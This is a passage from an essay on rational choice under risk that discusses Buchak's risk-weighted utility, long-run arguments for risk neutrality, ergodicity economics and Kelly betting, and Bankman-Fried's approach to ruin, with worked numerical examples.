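So a person who rejects expected utility for one-off choices has to reject one of the principles, not merely point out that the choices are one-off. Stefánsson (2020) notes in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse* that a person with the colleague's preferences must either prefer in a circle or break the rule that an option at least as good as another in every possible event is at least as good overall. Few people want to defend circular preferences, so a defender of the colleague has to give up the rule about events.

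### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Bernoulli explained caution by the curve of utility alone. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak adds that a person may also care about how a bet's possible results are spread, even after he has put the right utility on each. Two people with the same goals and beliefs can then reasonably disagree about a bet, because one is more willing to risk a bad result for the chance of a good one.

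To calculate a bet's risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, list its possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Start with the worst and add each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and p₃ is the probability of getting at least u₃. The function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has an r that lies below p and curves upwards, such as r(p) = p², which Buchak uses throughout her book. With that r, a 50 per cent chance of an improvement counts as 25 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance counts as 1 per cent.

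The philosopher Johanna Thoma applied this to Samuelson's colleague. Thoma, in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), assumed that each dollar has the same utility for him, so that all his caution comes from r. The single bet loses $100 at worst, and he has a 50 per cent chance of doing $300 better:

REU = −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25.

Suppose a man is offered an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. He scores a gamble by starting with the worst outcome and adding each further gain, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting it. One bet scores −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so he should refuse it. With two bets he can lose $200, win $100 or win $400, and he has a 75 per cent chance of at least $100 and a 25 per cent chance of $400. The score is −200 + 0.5625 × 300 + 0.0625 × 300 = −12.5, so he should refuse two as well. Three bets score +9.4, so he should accept three or any longer series.

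There is a simpler way to think about r(p) = p². The probability that two independent tries will both reach a given result is p², so the score equals the average of the worse of two tries. In a long series, two tries differ by little compared with the expected total, so the deduction for risk matters less and less. For a hundred of Samuelson's bets, the formula gives an expected value of $5,000 less a deduction of $845, a score of about 4,155. (Thoma gives 4,005, but her argument does not depend on the difference.)

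| Number of bets | Samuelson's bet: expected value | Score with r(p) = p² | Ten-per-cent bet: expected value | Score with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −25 | 0.5 | −0.85 |
| 3 | 150 | 9.4 | 1.5 | −1.9 |
| 10 | 500 | 236 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 829 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 4,155 | 50 | 24.8 |

The ten-per-cent bet needs 25 repetitions to become acceptable, because the weighting discounts rare wins the most. At first, adding more of these bets makes the score worse.

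Buchak's theory therefore fits the colleague's two answers, and expected utility does not. The theory also applies to the restaurant owner who has a 60 per cent chance of doubling her savings and a 40 per cent chance of losing them. If her savings count as 1, the choice scores −1 + 0.36 × 2 = −0.28, and she would need a 71 per cent chance of success to go ahead. Staking half as much only halves the score, so under this theory she should refuse the bet at any size if it is considered on its own, whereas under the Kelly rule the verdict depends on the size of the stake.

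### A life as one series of bets

Thoma thinks that nobody should consider such a bet in isolation. Her example is a commuter who can either cycle, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may arrive late or may arrive early enough for her to get a coffee. Suppose the utilities match Samuelson's bet, with the train as the gamble. If the commuter has r(p) = p² and considers two mornings together, she should cycle on both. If she considers three, she should take the train on all of them, even though the train gamble is the same. Including lunch can also change the answer, if she has to choose between a reliable, bland restaurant and one that is sometimes excellent and sometimes bad.

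Decision theorists commonly hold that a person should try to choose as she would if she considered everything relevant to the choice. On Buchak's theory, every other risk in her life is relevant, because it changes the score of the bet she is considering. She should therefore treat her life as one long series of risky choices and ask which plan for the whole series she prefers. Buchak proved that the average score per bet approaches its expected utility as the number of repetitions grows. Thoma argues that a person who plans ahead should then be almost risk-neutral about small bets. The colleague's refusal makes sense only if he ignores the other risks in his life.

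She points out that he was probably taking worse gambles every day by keeping some of his retirement savings in shares. Suppose he has $10,000 in shares, and their value in a year has a standard deviation of $1,500. With r(p) = p², Samuelson's bet scores −25 on its own but raises the score of his whole position by about $46, nearly its full expected value. He should take the bet even if his other risks had a standard deviation of only about $90, provided the toss is independent of them.

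People rarely treat separate choices as a series without help. Wulff and colleagues let 124 people, mostly students in Basel, sample from pairs of gambles before choosing between them, and analysed the 82 who chose systematically. Those who knew they would be paid from a hundred draws picked the gamble with the higher expected value more often than those who knew they would be paid from a single draw. A third group received one draw from each of their 16 choices, so luck would partly average out for them too. They chose like the single-draw group, and Wulff and colleagues concluded that they judged each choice separately.

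A defender of Buchak could reply that a person may reasonably consider her choices one at a time. Thoma answers that almost anything would then be permissible. Depending on how she grouped her mornings, the same person could refuse every train, accept every train, or accept only some. Buchak intended r to describe a lasting trait, somewhere between prudence and boldness, but r cannot guide or explain a person's choices if it fits every pattern of behaviour.

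### Where caution survives

Thoma had only speculated that her argument holds for many different small choices as well as for repetitions of the same one, and Wilkinson proved that it does. On Buchak's theory with any continuous r, a person should choose the option with the higher expected value if she will face a long enough series of other risky choices afterwards, even if she never faces that particular choice again.

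Wilkinson proved a similar result for expected utility, for people whose utility curves make them steadily bolder or steadily more cautious as they gain more. Someone whose utility is the square root of what she gains, starting from nothing, may refuse a bet once but accept it as part of a long enough series. Samuelson's theorem does not apply to her because she would accept the bet at some levels of wealth. But Wilkinson stated his result too broadly. Someone with utility u = −exp(−0.005 × wealth) − exp(−0.01 × wealth) grows steadily bolder as she becomes richer, yet she should refuse any number of Samuelson's bets at every level of wealth.

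Wilkinson then lists cases in which a cautious person does not become risk-neutral in the long run. One is a choice between options with the same expected value, such as a certain gain of 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing. A cautious person should prefer the certain gain however often she faces the choice. Her caution doesn't lower her average gain, so long-run results give no reason to object to it. Another is constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a person's willingness to take a bet never depends on what she has won or lost before, so a hundred repetitions of a bet are no more acceptable to her than one.

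Another problem is that the theorems hold for a long enough series of choices, and people make a limited number. Wilkinson's example is a donor with $50 to give. One charity will certainly cure one person of blindness. Another lobbies governments and has a 1 per cent chance of curing 101 people, so its expected value is higher, at 1.01 cures. Wilkinson reports that a donor with r(p) = p² should choose the lobbying charity if she will face the choice at least 11 times. The threshold is 55 times for r(p) = p⁴ and well over 1,000 for r(p) = p⁵.

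His own formula gives far larger numbers. For a donor with r(p) = p², eleven gifts to the lobbying charity score about 1.1, which is more than one certain cure but less than the eleven she gives up. She should prefer the lobbying charity only once the series reaches about 320,000 gifts, or about a million for a donor with r(p) = p⁴. Someone who gave every day for sixty years would make about 22,000 gifts. The correction helps Wilkinson's case, since even fairly moderate caution can justify choosing the certain cure throughout a lifetime of gifts. His figures for expected utility are sounder. A donor whose utility is the square root of the number of people cured should prefer the certain cure in any series of up to 2,540 gifts.

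The numbers are so large because the risky charity is only 1 per cent better on average. If the lobbying could cure 150 people instead of 101, about 270 gifts would be enough for the donor with r(p) = p². Long-run arguments are therefore strongest when the bet is clearly favourable, and weak when the advantage is so small that the donor could easily have misjudged it.

Wilkinson also argues that a person with a more extreme r can stay cautious about ordinary small choices, and that the r required is not so extreme in practice. He is right about the charities but wrong about Samuelson's bet. If the colleague has his $10,000 in shares and still refuses the bet because of how he weighs risk, his r(p) must be roughly p raised to a power of more than a trillion. With that r, his shares would be worth nothing to him. Like the people in Rabin's examples, he could defend his refusal only by accepting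 absurd conclusions about larger choices.

High stakes are the exception that matters most for careers, savings and moves abroad. No matter how many small choices a person will face, some choice is large enough for her caution to make a difference. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² will make many ten-per-cent bets at a stake of 1 and is offered a single one at a stake of 10. She should accept it if she still has about 550 of the small bets ahead of her. At a stake of 100 she would need about 55,000, or one a day for 150 years. The required number grows with the square of the stake because the spread of the small bets' combined result grows only with the square root of their number.

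Thoma thinks Buchak's theory is no real alternative to expected utility if the two agree about small bets. Wilkinson replies that a theory most needs to get the largest choices right. His examples include a first choice of career and Katharine McCormick's decision to fund research on the contraceptive pill. He adds that nobody would reject utilitarianism just because it agrees with its rivals about most everyday decisions.

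### Whether a person can rely on her later choices

Thoma's argument depends on what philosophers call resolute choice. A resolute person compares whole plans at the start, picks the best, and sticks to it even if she would later prefer to do something else. If the colleague faces one of Samuelson's bets on each of a hundred days, he prefers accepting all of them to accepting none. If he is resolute, he will accept the bet on the hundredth day, although by then it is a single bet and he would rather refuse it.

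A sophisticated person instead predicts what she will want to do later and chooses the best option now given that prediction. The colleague can foresee that he will refuse the hundredth bet, so on the ninety-ninth day he faces what amounts to a single bet, and he refuses that too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so he refuses every bet. Beforehand, he would pay up to about $4,155 to someone who could force him to accept all hundred, although he could have had them for free.

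Stefánsson accepts this result and calls it a tragedy. He thinks a person can choose only for her present self. She can intend to accept tomorrow's bet, and she can remove tomorrow's option to refuse, but she cannot make tomorrow's choice today. He divides the colleague into a hundred successive selves who each decide about one bet. The last self is in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

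With r(p) = p², the colleague's plan fails only because the last self refuses. If the ninety-ninth self could count on the hundredth to accept, he would accept too, because two bets score −12.5 and one scores −25. Every earlier self would then do the same. But the hundredth self has no later bet to count on, so he refuses. The ninety-ninth knows this and refuses too, as does every self before him.

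Stefánsson concludes that people who prefer the series to the single bet should look for ways to bind themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. They can also make one decision for the whole series, as an employee does when she signs up for automatic monthly investments and would have to act to skip a month. If she lacks such devices, he thinks, a cautious person may do worse over her lifetime than a bold one and still not be irrational. He also argues against resolute choice. If the colleague's successive selves ought to keep to a joint plan that the later ones do not want to follow, then separate people in a prisoner's dilemma ought to cooperate too, and few philosophers believe they should.

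Thoma gives several reasons for assuming resolute choice anyway. Critics of expected utility often rely on it to avoid sure losses such as the colleague's $4,155. People also manage something like it when they hold an investment for its long-term return although they could sell at any time. Reasoning backwards from the last bet also fails if nobody knows which bet will be the last. A person who thinks more bets will probably follow has reason to accept the present one, even if she only predicts her later choices and makes no binding plan.

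Other uncertainty can also stop the chain of refusals. Stefánsson's argument depends on the last self refusing. If the colleague still has his $10,000 in shares on the hundredth day, and does not yet know what they will be worth, Samuelson's bet is worth about $46 to that self, so he accepts. All the earlier selves can then accept without resolving to do so or binding themselves in advance. Wilkinson reaches a similar but more general conclusion about sophisticated choice and a third rule, self-predictive choice, under which a person assigns probabilities to her own later decisions. With enough risky choices still ahead of her, either rule will usually lead a cautious person to the option with the higher expected value.

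Under these two rules, a cautious person should become more cautious as she ages, because she has fewer choices left and each one accounts for more of the remaining uncertainty. Wilkinson's examples are a person deciding how to divide her estate and an elderly philanthropist deciding where to leave a fortune. He notes that this fits the common advice to move savings out of risky investments as retirement approaches, and that the advice can make sense even for someone who values every dollar equally.

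### Which choices are large enough

Given these arguments, there is little reason to refuse small favourable bets. The translator cannot use Buchak's argument to justify her hesitation to send an email, because a quarter of an hour is tiny compared with everything else in her life that could go better or worse. This holds even if she is bad at sticking to plans.

The restaurant owner can appeal to Buchak's theory but may not need it, because Bernoulli's curve is enough to rule out staking all her savings. Bernoulli's curve allows a stake of about a fifth, and Buchak's theory makes a practical difference at that smaller stake, where a loss would hurt but she could recover. Under Buchak's theory, with r(p) = p² and a 60 per cent chance of doubling the money, she should refuse if she has no other risks. She should accept once the uncertainty in the rest of her future has a standard deviation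 of about 1.2 times the stake, or $12,000 for a stake of $10,000. A 30-year-old cook's earnings over the rest of her working life can easily vary by more than that, while a retired woman on a fixed pension may have almost no other uncertainty. If so, the cook should open the restaurant and the retired woman should not, even if they have the same savings, odds and attitude to risk.

This calculation assumes that the other risks are independent of the restaurant. If a recession closes the restaurant and also makes it harder to find work in someone else's kitchen, the cook's uncertain earnings protect her much less. She would need to know how often the restaurant's failure and a shortage of other work would coincide, and she can't learn that from a general theory.

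The calculation also puts every outcome on one scale, so that good luck in one part of life makes up for bad luck in another. This is plausible for money, but it is harder to believe that a run of successful projects would make up for a bad marriage, or a good pension for a career spent on the wrong work. Someone who does not think of her life as a single total has to consider each part separately. Each part may include only one or two large choices, and the hundreds of small bets she makes elsewhere do not reduce their risk.

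Even if she knew all this, she would still have to decide whether it is reasonable to be cautious about the spread of outcomes after she has already counted how bad each one would be. Her answer depends on whether she accepts the rule about events that Samuelson's colleague breaks. Expected utility theory requires her to follow that rule, but Buchak's theory does not. If she finds it senseless to break the rule, she has a reason to go by expected utility even for a choice she will make only once. If breaking it still seems sensible after she has thought it through, neither Samuelson's theorem nor the prospect of a long life shows that she is wrong.

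## Whether ruin is more than a very bad outcome

Buchak and her critics disagree about how much weight a person may give to the worst outcomes, but both sides treat ruin as an outcome with a low utility, which a good enough chance of something better can outweigh. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, rejects this. HdM Stuttgart's *Ergodicity and the Revolutionizing of Systems* (2021) quotes him as saying that "the presence of ruin does not allow cost-benefit analyses". Taleb credits the physicist Ole Peters with showing how serious the mistake is.

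### A coin with a good average and a bad typical result

Peters's standard example is a coin flip that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The player stakes everything in every round and cannot add or withdraw money. One round multiplies his wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 on average, so the bet looks good.

If each toss of a fair coin multiplies a player's money by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails, he gains 5 per cent per toss on average. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply his money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical player throws 50 of each in 100 rounds, which turns $100 into $100 × 0.9^50, or about 52 cents. After 200 rounds he has less than a cent. The average over all possible sequences of 100 tosses is 1.05^100, or about 131 times the starting sum, but about 98 per cent of that average comes from the luckiest 1 per cent of players, who throw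 at least 62 heads. Only 14 per cent of players finish ahead. No single toss can take everything, but the typical player is ruined for practical purposes.

Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, compares this with playing many such coins at once. If the player splits his $100 equally among a hundred coins and tosses each once, he has an 86 per cent chance of coming out ahead and an expected gain of 5 per cent. The expected gain is a good guide here because he will receive something close to it.

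Physicists call a process ergodic when one individual's average over time equals the average over many individuals at one moment. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Peters is a professor, his textbook with Alexander Adamou, *An Introduction to Ergodicity Economics* (2025), focuses on cases where the two averages differ. Peters gives the example of a government that points to a growing economy while a worker's pay does not grow.

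Peters argues that a person lives through only one sequence of bets, so she should choose whatever makes her wealth grow fastest over time. If each bet adds or subtracts a fixed sum, she should maximise expected money, but if each bet multiplies her wealth, she should maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth, as Kelly's gambler does. For this coin, that means staking a quarter of her wealth each round, which turns the typical result after 100 rounds from a loss of 99.5 per cent into a gain of 86 per cent. Peters (2011) concluded in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that Bernoulli had found the formula for long-run growth by accident while trying to describe how people value money.

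### The economists' reply

In a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, Peters went further and accused economics of assuming ergodicity throughout. He wrote that he does not collect the average results of his "multiverse clones". Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, replied that expected utility theory needs no clones, because expected utility is only a number for ranking options before the result is known, and nobody has to receive it. Quiggin (2020), in *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, describes expected utility as starting from preferences about uncertainty at one moment, and Peters as starting from how things develop over time.

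The critics are right that the coin does not refute expected utility. Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would decline the bet, because the utility gained when wealth is multiplied by 1.5 is smaller than the utility lost when it is multiplied by 0.6. The coin refutes only the rule of maximising expected money with one's whole wealth at stake, which Bernoulli had already refuted in 1738.

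Doctor and colleagues also argue against growth as a goal. Suppose someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, so she is certain to end with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies her wealth by ten with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by a 1 followed by 200,000 zeros. Nearly everyone would choose B, which gives her a better than 99.9 per cent chance of ending with $10 million. But A has the higher average growth rate, because B's rare loss is large enough to dominate the average logarithm of wealth.

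The example is artificial, and Peters could answer that three rounds are too few for a growth rate to mean much. But he would then be conceding that growth is a poor guide to a short series. The example also counts against Bernoulli's logarithm, which ranks the two processes in the same order as the growth rate does. Expected utility theory lets someone avoid the absurd choice by using a utility curve on which losing everything is very bad but not infinitely bad.

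Their other objections are more relevant to ordinary life. People spend money throughout their lives, more of it when they have children, and try to avoid years of poverty. They do not try to maximise their wealth on the day they die. A growth rate also cannot be defined for outcomes that are not quantities.

Toda (2023), another economist, complained that Peters's article never defines the economic problem it is meant to solve. But the theory makes at least one testable prediction, which Meder and colleagues (2021) tested in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. They gave people about $150 and had them choose between pairs of even-chance gambles, which added or subtracted money in one condition and multiplied what the person had in the other. People behaved as if their utility was roughly linear for the additive gambles and roughly logarithmic for the multiplicative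 ones, as Peters's theory predicts.

Doctor and colleagues, who discussed an early version of this work, doubt that it shows people maximising growth. The experimenters paid out on ten randomly drawn rounds out of 312 and ruled out final sums below zero or above about $560. Multiplied results are also much harder to foresee than added ones, and people tend to be more cautious when they cannot judge the odds. Either the payment rules or this difficulty could explain why people were more cautious in the multiplying condition, so the close match to the logarithm is weaker evidence for Peters than it looks.

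### Samuelson's objection to growth as a goal

Peters complains that expected utility leaves people free to choose almost any utility curve, which they can use to excuse recklessness. Samuelson had defended this freedom against admirers of Kelly's rule. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted in 2011), he grants that, over enough plays, someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will almost certainly end up richer than he will by following his own taste for risk. He saw no reason to change his taste. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he had already called it a fallacy to infer from this that he should.

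His 1971 example, which the teaching site Fight Finance presents alongside Peters's coin, illustrates the disagreement. His coin multiplies wealth by 2.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. The average result is 1.5 times the stake, but a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 0.81, so a growth maximiser will not bet her whole wealth on it.

Now take someone whose utility is the square root of her wealth. One toss gives her an expected utility 1.095 times that of refusing, so she accepts, and she accepts every later round whatever has happened before. She would value a hundred rounds as much as having 83 million times her present wealth for certain. After those rounds she would typically have 0.003 per cent of her present wealth, and she has an 18 per cent chance of being ahead. Peters would call this reckless. On Samuelson's view, accepting is what she wants, and the fact that other people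 will probably end up richer doesn't show that she has made a mistake.

Someone who still held that preference after seeing these numbers would be very unusual, so Peters has a fair point about how people might misuse a utility curve. But his own rule is also a preference. The textbook's decision axiom, as Abramowitz states it, is that people seek to maximise the growth rate of their capital over time. Nothing about time requires a person to want that, though time does explain why the typical result differs from the average, which is worth knowing before choosing a curve.

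Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly's rule but accepts nearly all of this. He simulated a gambler who starts with $1,000 and stakes the Kelly fraction on 700 bets in a row, each with an edge of 14 per cent. Across 1,000 runs the median result was $17,269, and 166 runs ended with more than $100,000. But 130 runs ended without a profit, and the worst left the gambler with $18. Staking half as much lowered the median to $8,043 and the number of runs without a profit to 46.

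The long run in which Kelly betting outperforms other strategies can also be too long for the person relying on it. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* found this for many business ventures and undiversified speculative investments. The same is true of the ten-per-cent bet, where a player staking the Kelly amount needs about 1,150 bets, or 22 years at one a week, for expected growth to reach two standard deviations.

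### Short series and the typical result

Over a short series of bets, Kelly's rule does not quite give the best typical result, though many people defend it on that ground. Long (2026), in *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events*, worked out which stake gives the highest median result when a player makes the same bet a fixed number of times and always stakes the same share of the bankroll.

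The method replaces the true chance of winning in Kelly's formula with the largest number of wins the player has at least an even chance of reaching, divided by the number of bets. The coin in Haghani and Dewey's experiment, for example, lands heads 60 per cent of the time and pays even money. In three flips, the player has a 65 per cent chance of at least two heads but only a 22 per cent chance of three. The substitute probability is therefore 2/3, and the best stake is a third of the bankroll instead of Kelly's fifth.

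The same method works for a more cautious player, who wants the highest result she can be 90 per cent sure of reaching. She uses the number of wins she has a 90 per cent chance of reaching.

| Flips of the 60 per cent coin | Stake with the best median | Stake with the best result at 90 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | nothing |
| 3 | 33% | nothing |
| 10 | 20% | nothing |
| 100 | 20% | 8% |
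| 1,000 | 20% | 16% |

Long proved that all such stakes approach the Kelly stake as the number of bets grows. With few bets they are far apart. For a single flip the two players should do opposite things, and mathematics alone does not determine which of them is right. In *A resource theory of gambling*, Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) found a similar result by asking which strategy gives a gambler the best chance of reaching a chosen return in a limited number of bets. Each target corresponds to a degree of risk aversion in ordinary expected utility theory, with Kelly's rule as one case. Over a short series, then, the best stakes depend on the gambler's own taste for risk, as Samuelson said.

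### What ruin costs

Like Kelly's rule, the growth rule treats ruin as infinitely bad, so no prize could justify even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything. In practice, everyone accepts such risks, for example by crossing a road to buy a newspaper when a car might kill them.

Ruin differs from other losses in one respect, because it takes away later bets as well as money. Suppose a poker player has a bankroll of $60,000, earns $30,000 a year more from poker than she could elsewhere, and expects to play for ten more years. Someone offers her a bet with a 75 per cent chance of winning $100,000 and a 25 per cent chance of losing the whole bankroll. Counting only the money in the bet, its expected value is 0.75 × 100,000 − 0.25 × 60,000 = $60,000.

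If losing the bankroll would end her career, it would also cost her $300,000 in future earnings. The bet is then worth 0.75 × 100,000 − 0.25 × 360,000 = −$15,000, and she should refuse it even if she cares only about expected money. If she could save up a new bankroll in two years, ruin would cost her $120,000 in all, and the bet would be worth +$45,000.

Expected utility theory can handle ruin without a special rule, as long as the utility of being ruined includes everything that ruin would prevent. Taleb's warning is useful to people who leave this out, as a player easily does when he judges each bet separately, but it does not show that the calculation is impossible.

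### Bankman-Fried and the repeated bet on the world

Someone who wants money in order to give it away may have much less reason to fear ruin. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, set out to become rich for this purpose. In a December 2020 Twitter thread, he discussed a bet with a one in ten chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Under Kelly's rule, a bettor would stake about a tenth of the bankroll. He said he would stake about half, because his utility was closer to linear than to logarithmic.

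If he staked half his bankroll, his wealth would still grow over a long series of bets, though at less than 40 per cent of the Kelly rate. With a fully linear utility, his best choice would have been to stake all of it. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* (2024) derives this for favourable bets in general.

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything, and whether he would keep playing it double or nothing. Bankman-Fried checked that the second Earth would add as much value as the first, then accepted. Cowen suggested that he would play his way into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead reach "an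 enormously valuable existence".

Each round has a 51 per cent chance of doubling the number of worlds and otherwise destroys everything, so it multiplies the expected number of worlds by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02^10 = 1.22 worlds, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51^10, or 0.12 per cent, in which case there are 1,024 worlds. If each world counts equally, every further round raises the expected value by another 2 per cent, so the bettor should never stop, even though never stopping is certain to destroy everything.

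Some non-linear utilities cause the same trouble. A player whose utility is the square root of the number of worlds would refuse at 51 per cent, but at 75 per cent she would accept every round, because 0.75 × √2 is 1.06, and she too would never stop. Any utility that grows by at least a fixed proportion with each doubling has this problem at good enough odds. An upper limit on utility removes the problem in principle, but if Bankman-Fried thought that 1,000 worlds were as good as any larger number, he would still play until he had 512, with a 0.23 per cent chance of getting there. To refuse at the start, he would have to value a second world noticeably less than the first, or give extra weight to the worst outcome, as Buchak allows.

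### The altruist's argument

For ordinary sums of money, the case for risk neutrality is better than the Earth game suggests. Bankman-Fried explained it in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. A person's second million adds less to her own life than the first, but curing a thousandth patient does as much good as curing the first. He thought donors could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, said that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for someone who wanted the money for himself, but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

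Bankman-Fried used this reasoning when he started FTX. He gave it a 20 per cent chance of any success, and he was the most optimistic person at the company. He went ahead because the largest exchanges earned billions a year.

The argument is stronger when many people share the same goals. Suppose a hundred altruists who support the same charities each stake all their money on a separate bet with a ten per cent chance of winning. About ninety of them will lose everything, but the group has an 88 per cent chance of having more to give than it started with. Patients benefit equally whichever donor pays for their treatment. Even Peters accepts averages in such a case. Doctor and colleagues quote him as allowing that an average over many people is meaningful if they pool their payouts.

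Bankman-Fried did not meet these conditions, though. Wiblin introduced him as the largest single source of money for the causes he supported, so his ruin would not average out against other donors' successes. The odds must also be right. The Earth game breaks even at exactly 50 per cent, and ten rounds would be worth 0.82 worlds on average at 49 per cent, compared with 1.22 at 51 per cent. *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (Confino, 2024) reports that Silver, after many interviews, judged Bankman-Fried "terrible at risk assessment" and unable to take seriously the possibility that Bitcoin might fall.

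When Alameda's bets failed, Sam Bankman-Fried covered the losses with deposits from FTX's customers. The exchange collapsed in 2022, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. The customers had not agreed to risk their savings on his estimate of the odds, so arguments about what an altruist may do with his own money don't apply to their deposits.

A retired actuary, reviewing Silver's book in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Bros Behaving Badly*, wrote that people like Bankman-Fried ignore the probability of ruin. In Silver's more disturbing account, Bankman-Fried saw the risk and decided that it did not count for much. Silver said in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024) that Bankman-Fried was almost proud of the probability of ruin and thought that anyone unwilling to ruin himself was doing something wrong.

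### A group that leads while its members are ruined

Silver's discussion of start-ups in *On the Edge* suggests a social version of the altruist's argument. A society may gain when some people risk everything, even if most of them lose, because everyone can use what the few successes produce. This could be true even if the founders are choosing badly. Varma notes in *Art of risking everything* (2024) that Silver seems to regard venture capitalists as rational and founders as irrational for accepting such a high chance of ruin.

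Varma imagines three groups of people. The first takes no financial risks, the second stakes the Kelly fraction on each favourable venture, and the third stakes everything each time. Nearly everyone in the third group is ruined, but the rare survivor becomes so rich that the group has by far the highest average wealth. Peters's coin game is a milder version in which nobody's wealth reaches exactly zero.

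| What each member stakes per round | Average wealth after 100 rounds (start = 1) | Typical wealth | Members who finish ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | none |
| A quarter (the Kelly stake) | 3.5 | 1.9 | 69% |
| Everything | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |

Varma concludes that the boldest group may do best for someone who cares more about the group than about himself, but he sees little sign that Silver's competitive risk-takers think that way. The average in the last row is also reliable only for a very large group. Among a hundred members, there is a 35 per cent chance that nobody throws the 62 heads needed to reach 131 times the starting wealth. If nobody does, the group's expected average is only about 2, less than the Kelly group's 3.5.

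Bankman-Fried said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people who want to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful people, and perhaps among the least successful too.

A society can also have bold ventures with less ruin if the people taking the risks share their money. Suppose a hundred founders each make three ten-per-cent bets in a row with everything they have. On average they finish with 3.4 times their starting money, but there is a 90 per cent chance that all hundred are broke. If they share their money equally after each round, the average is still 3.4 times, but the group typically ends with about three times what it had. Venture capital does some of this sharing. Varma cites the legal scholars Brian Broughman and Matthew Wansley, who argue that investors persuade founders to take large risks by letting them sell some shares early and making failure less harsh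 for them. Adam Neumann, the founder of the office-rental company WeWork, made a fortune although the company went bankrupt.

Society's interest in risky ventures does not oblige anyone to risk everything on one. It is a better reason for investors, employers and governments to cover part of a founder's losses, since they gain from the successes. Someone about to stake her savings should ask how much of the upside she would keep, because the benefit to everyone else will not help her if she fails.

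### The coin tossed once

Someone who could toss Peters's coin only once, with all her wealth, would have an even chance of finishing with 1.5 times her money or 0.6 times. The steady shrinkage of 5 per cent a round would not describe her situation, because it appears only over many rounds. Abramowitz, who accepts Peters's approach, says in *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) and elsewhere that whether to take the single toss has no definite answer until one knows what else will happen to the player's wealth.

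The answer can depend largely on her other resources. If she stakes $1,000 of savings and has another $3,000 that the bet cannot touch, she is staking a quarter of her wealth, which is the Kelly stake. If she has only another $1,000, she is staking half, and repeated bets at that fraction would neither grow nor shrink her typical wealth. If the $1,000 is all she has or will ever have, she should still refuse under the growth rule, but the long run is no longer the reason. She would be refusing because a 40 per cent loss matters more to her than a 50 per cent gain, which is Bernoulli's explanation.

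The growth argument still fails for a single choice if the player aims for the best typical result. With the 60 per cent coin, a player with that aim who will flip only once would stake everything she has, because she is more likely than not to double it. A cautious rule for a single choice has to be based on how much the person choosing minds losing.

The rule helps even less with choices whose outcomes can't be measured in money. Someone deciding whether to marry or enter a monastery has no growth rate to maximise, but she can still ask, as the poker player did, which later choices a bad result would rule out.

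## Choices that cannot be undone and have no known odds

Duke calls moving to another city for a job a bet. People also bet, in this loose sense, when they marry, have a child, emigrate or commit themselves to a vocation, because they give something up for an uncertain result. But the poker player's rule relies on features of poker that these choices lack. If a player needs one more heart and nine of the 47 cards he has not seen are hearts, he knows that the next card has a 19 per cent chance of being a heart. He counts gains and losses in the same chips. He sees the result within minutes, then plays another hand.

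A nurse deciding whether to emigrate can look up hospital salaries abroad, but not her chance of being lonely there. She has no single scale for comparing her gains and losses, since a better salary does not obviously make up for seeing her parents once a year. She may need ten years to judge how the move turned out, and she will never know how her life at home would have gone. If the move goes badly she can return, but she will be older, and her job and some of her friends may be gone.

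Statistics about other people are only a partial guide to one's own odds. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit remarks in *Big Decisions* (2006) that marrying is rare in each person's life but common across a society. A government can therefore plan for many marriages at once. A couple may know what share of all marriages last, but that share is their own chance only if they are typical, which they rarely know.

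The nurse could still calculate whether to emigrate, using her degrees of belief in place of known odds and a utility scale that covers loneliness as well as pay. Her numbers would be rough, but they could be enough if one option were much better than the other. A harder problem is that emigrating may change what she wants, so that she later judges the result on a different scale from the one she used to choose.

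### Decisions that change the person who makes them

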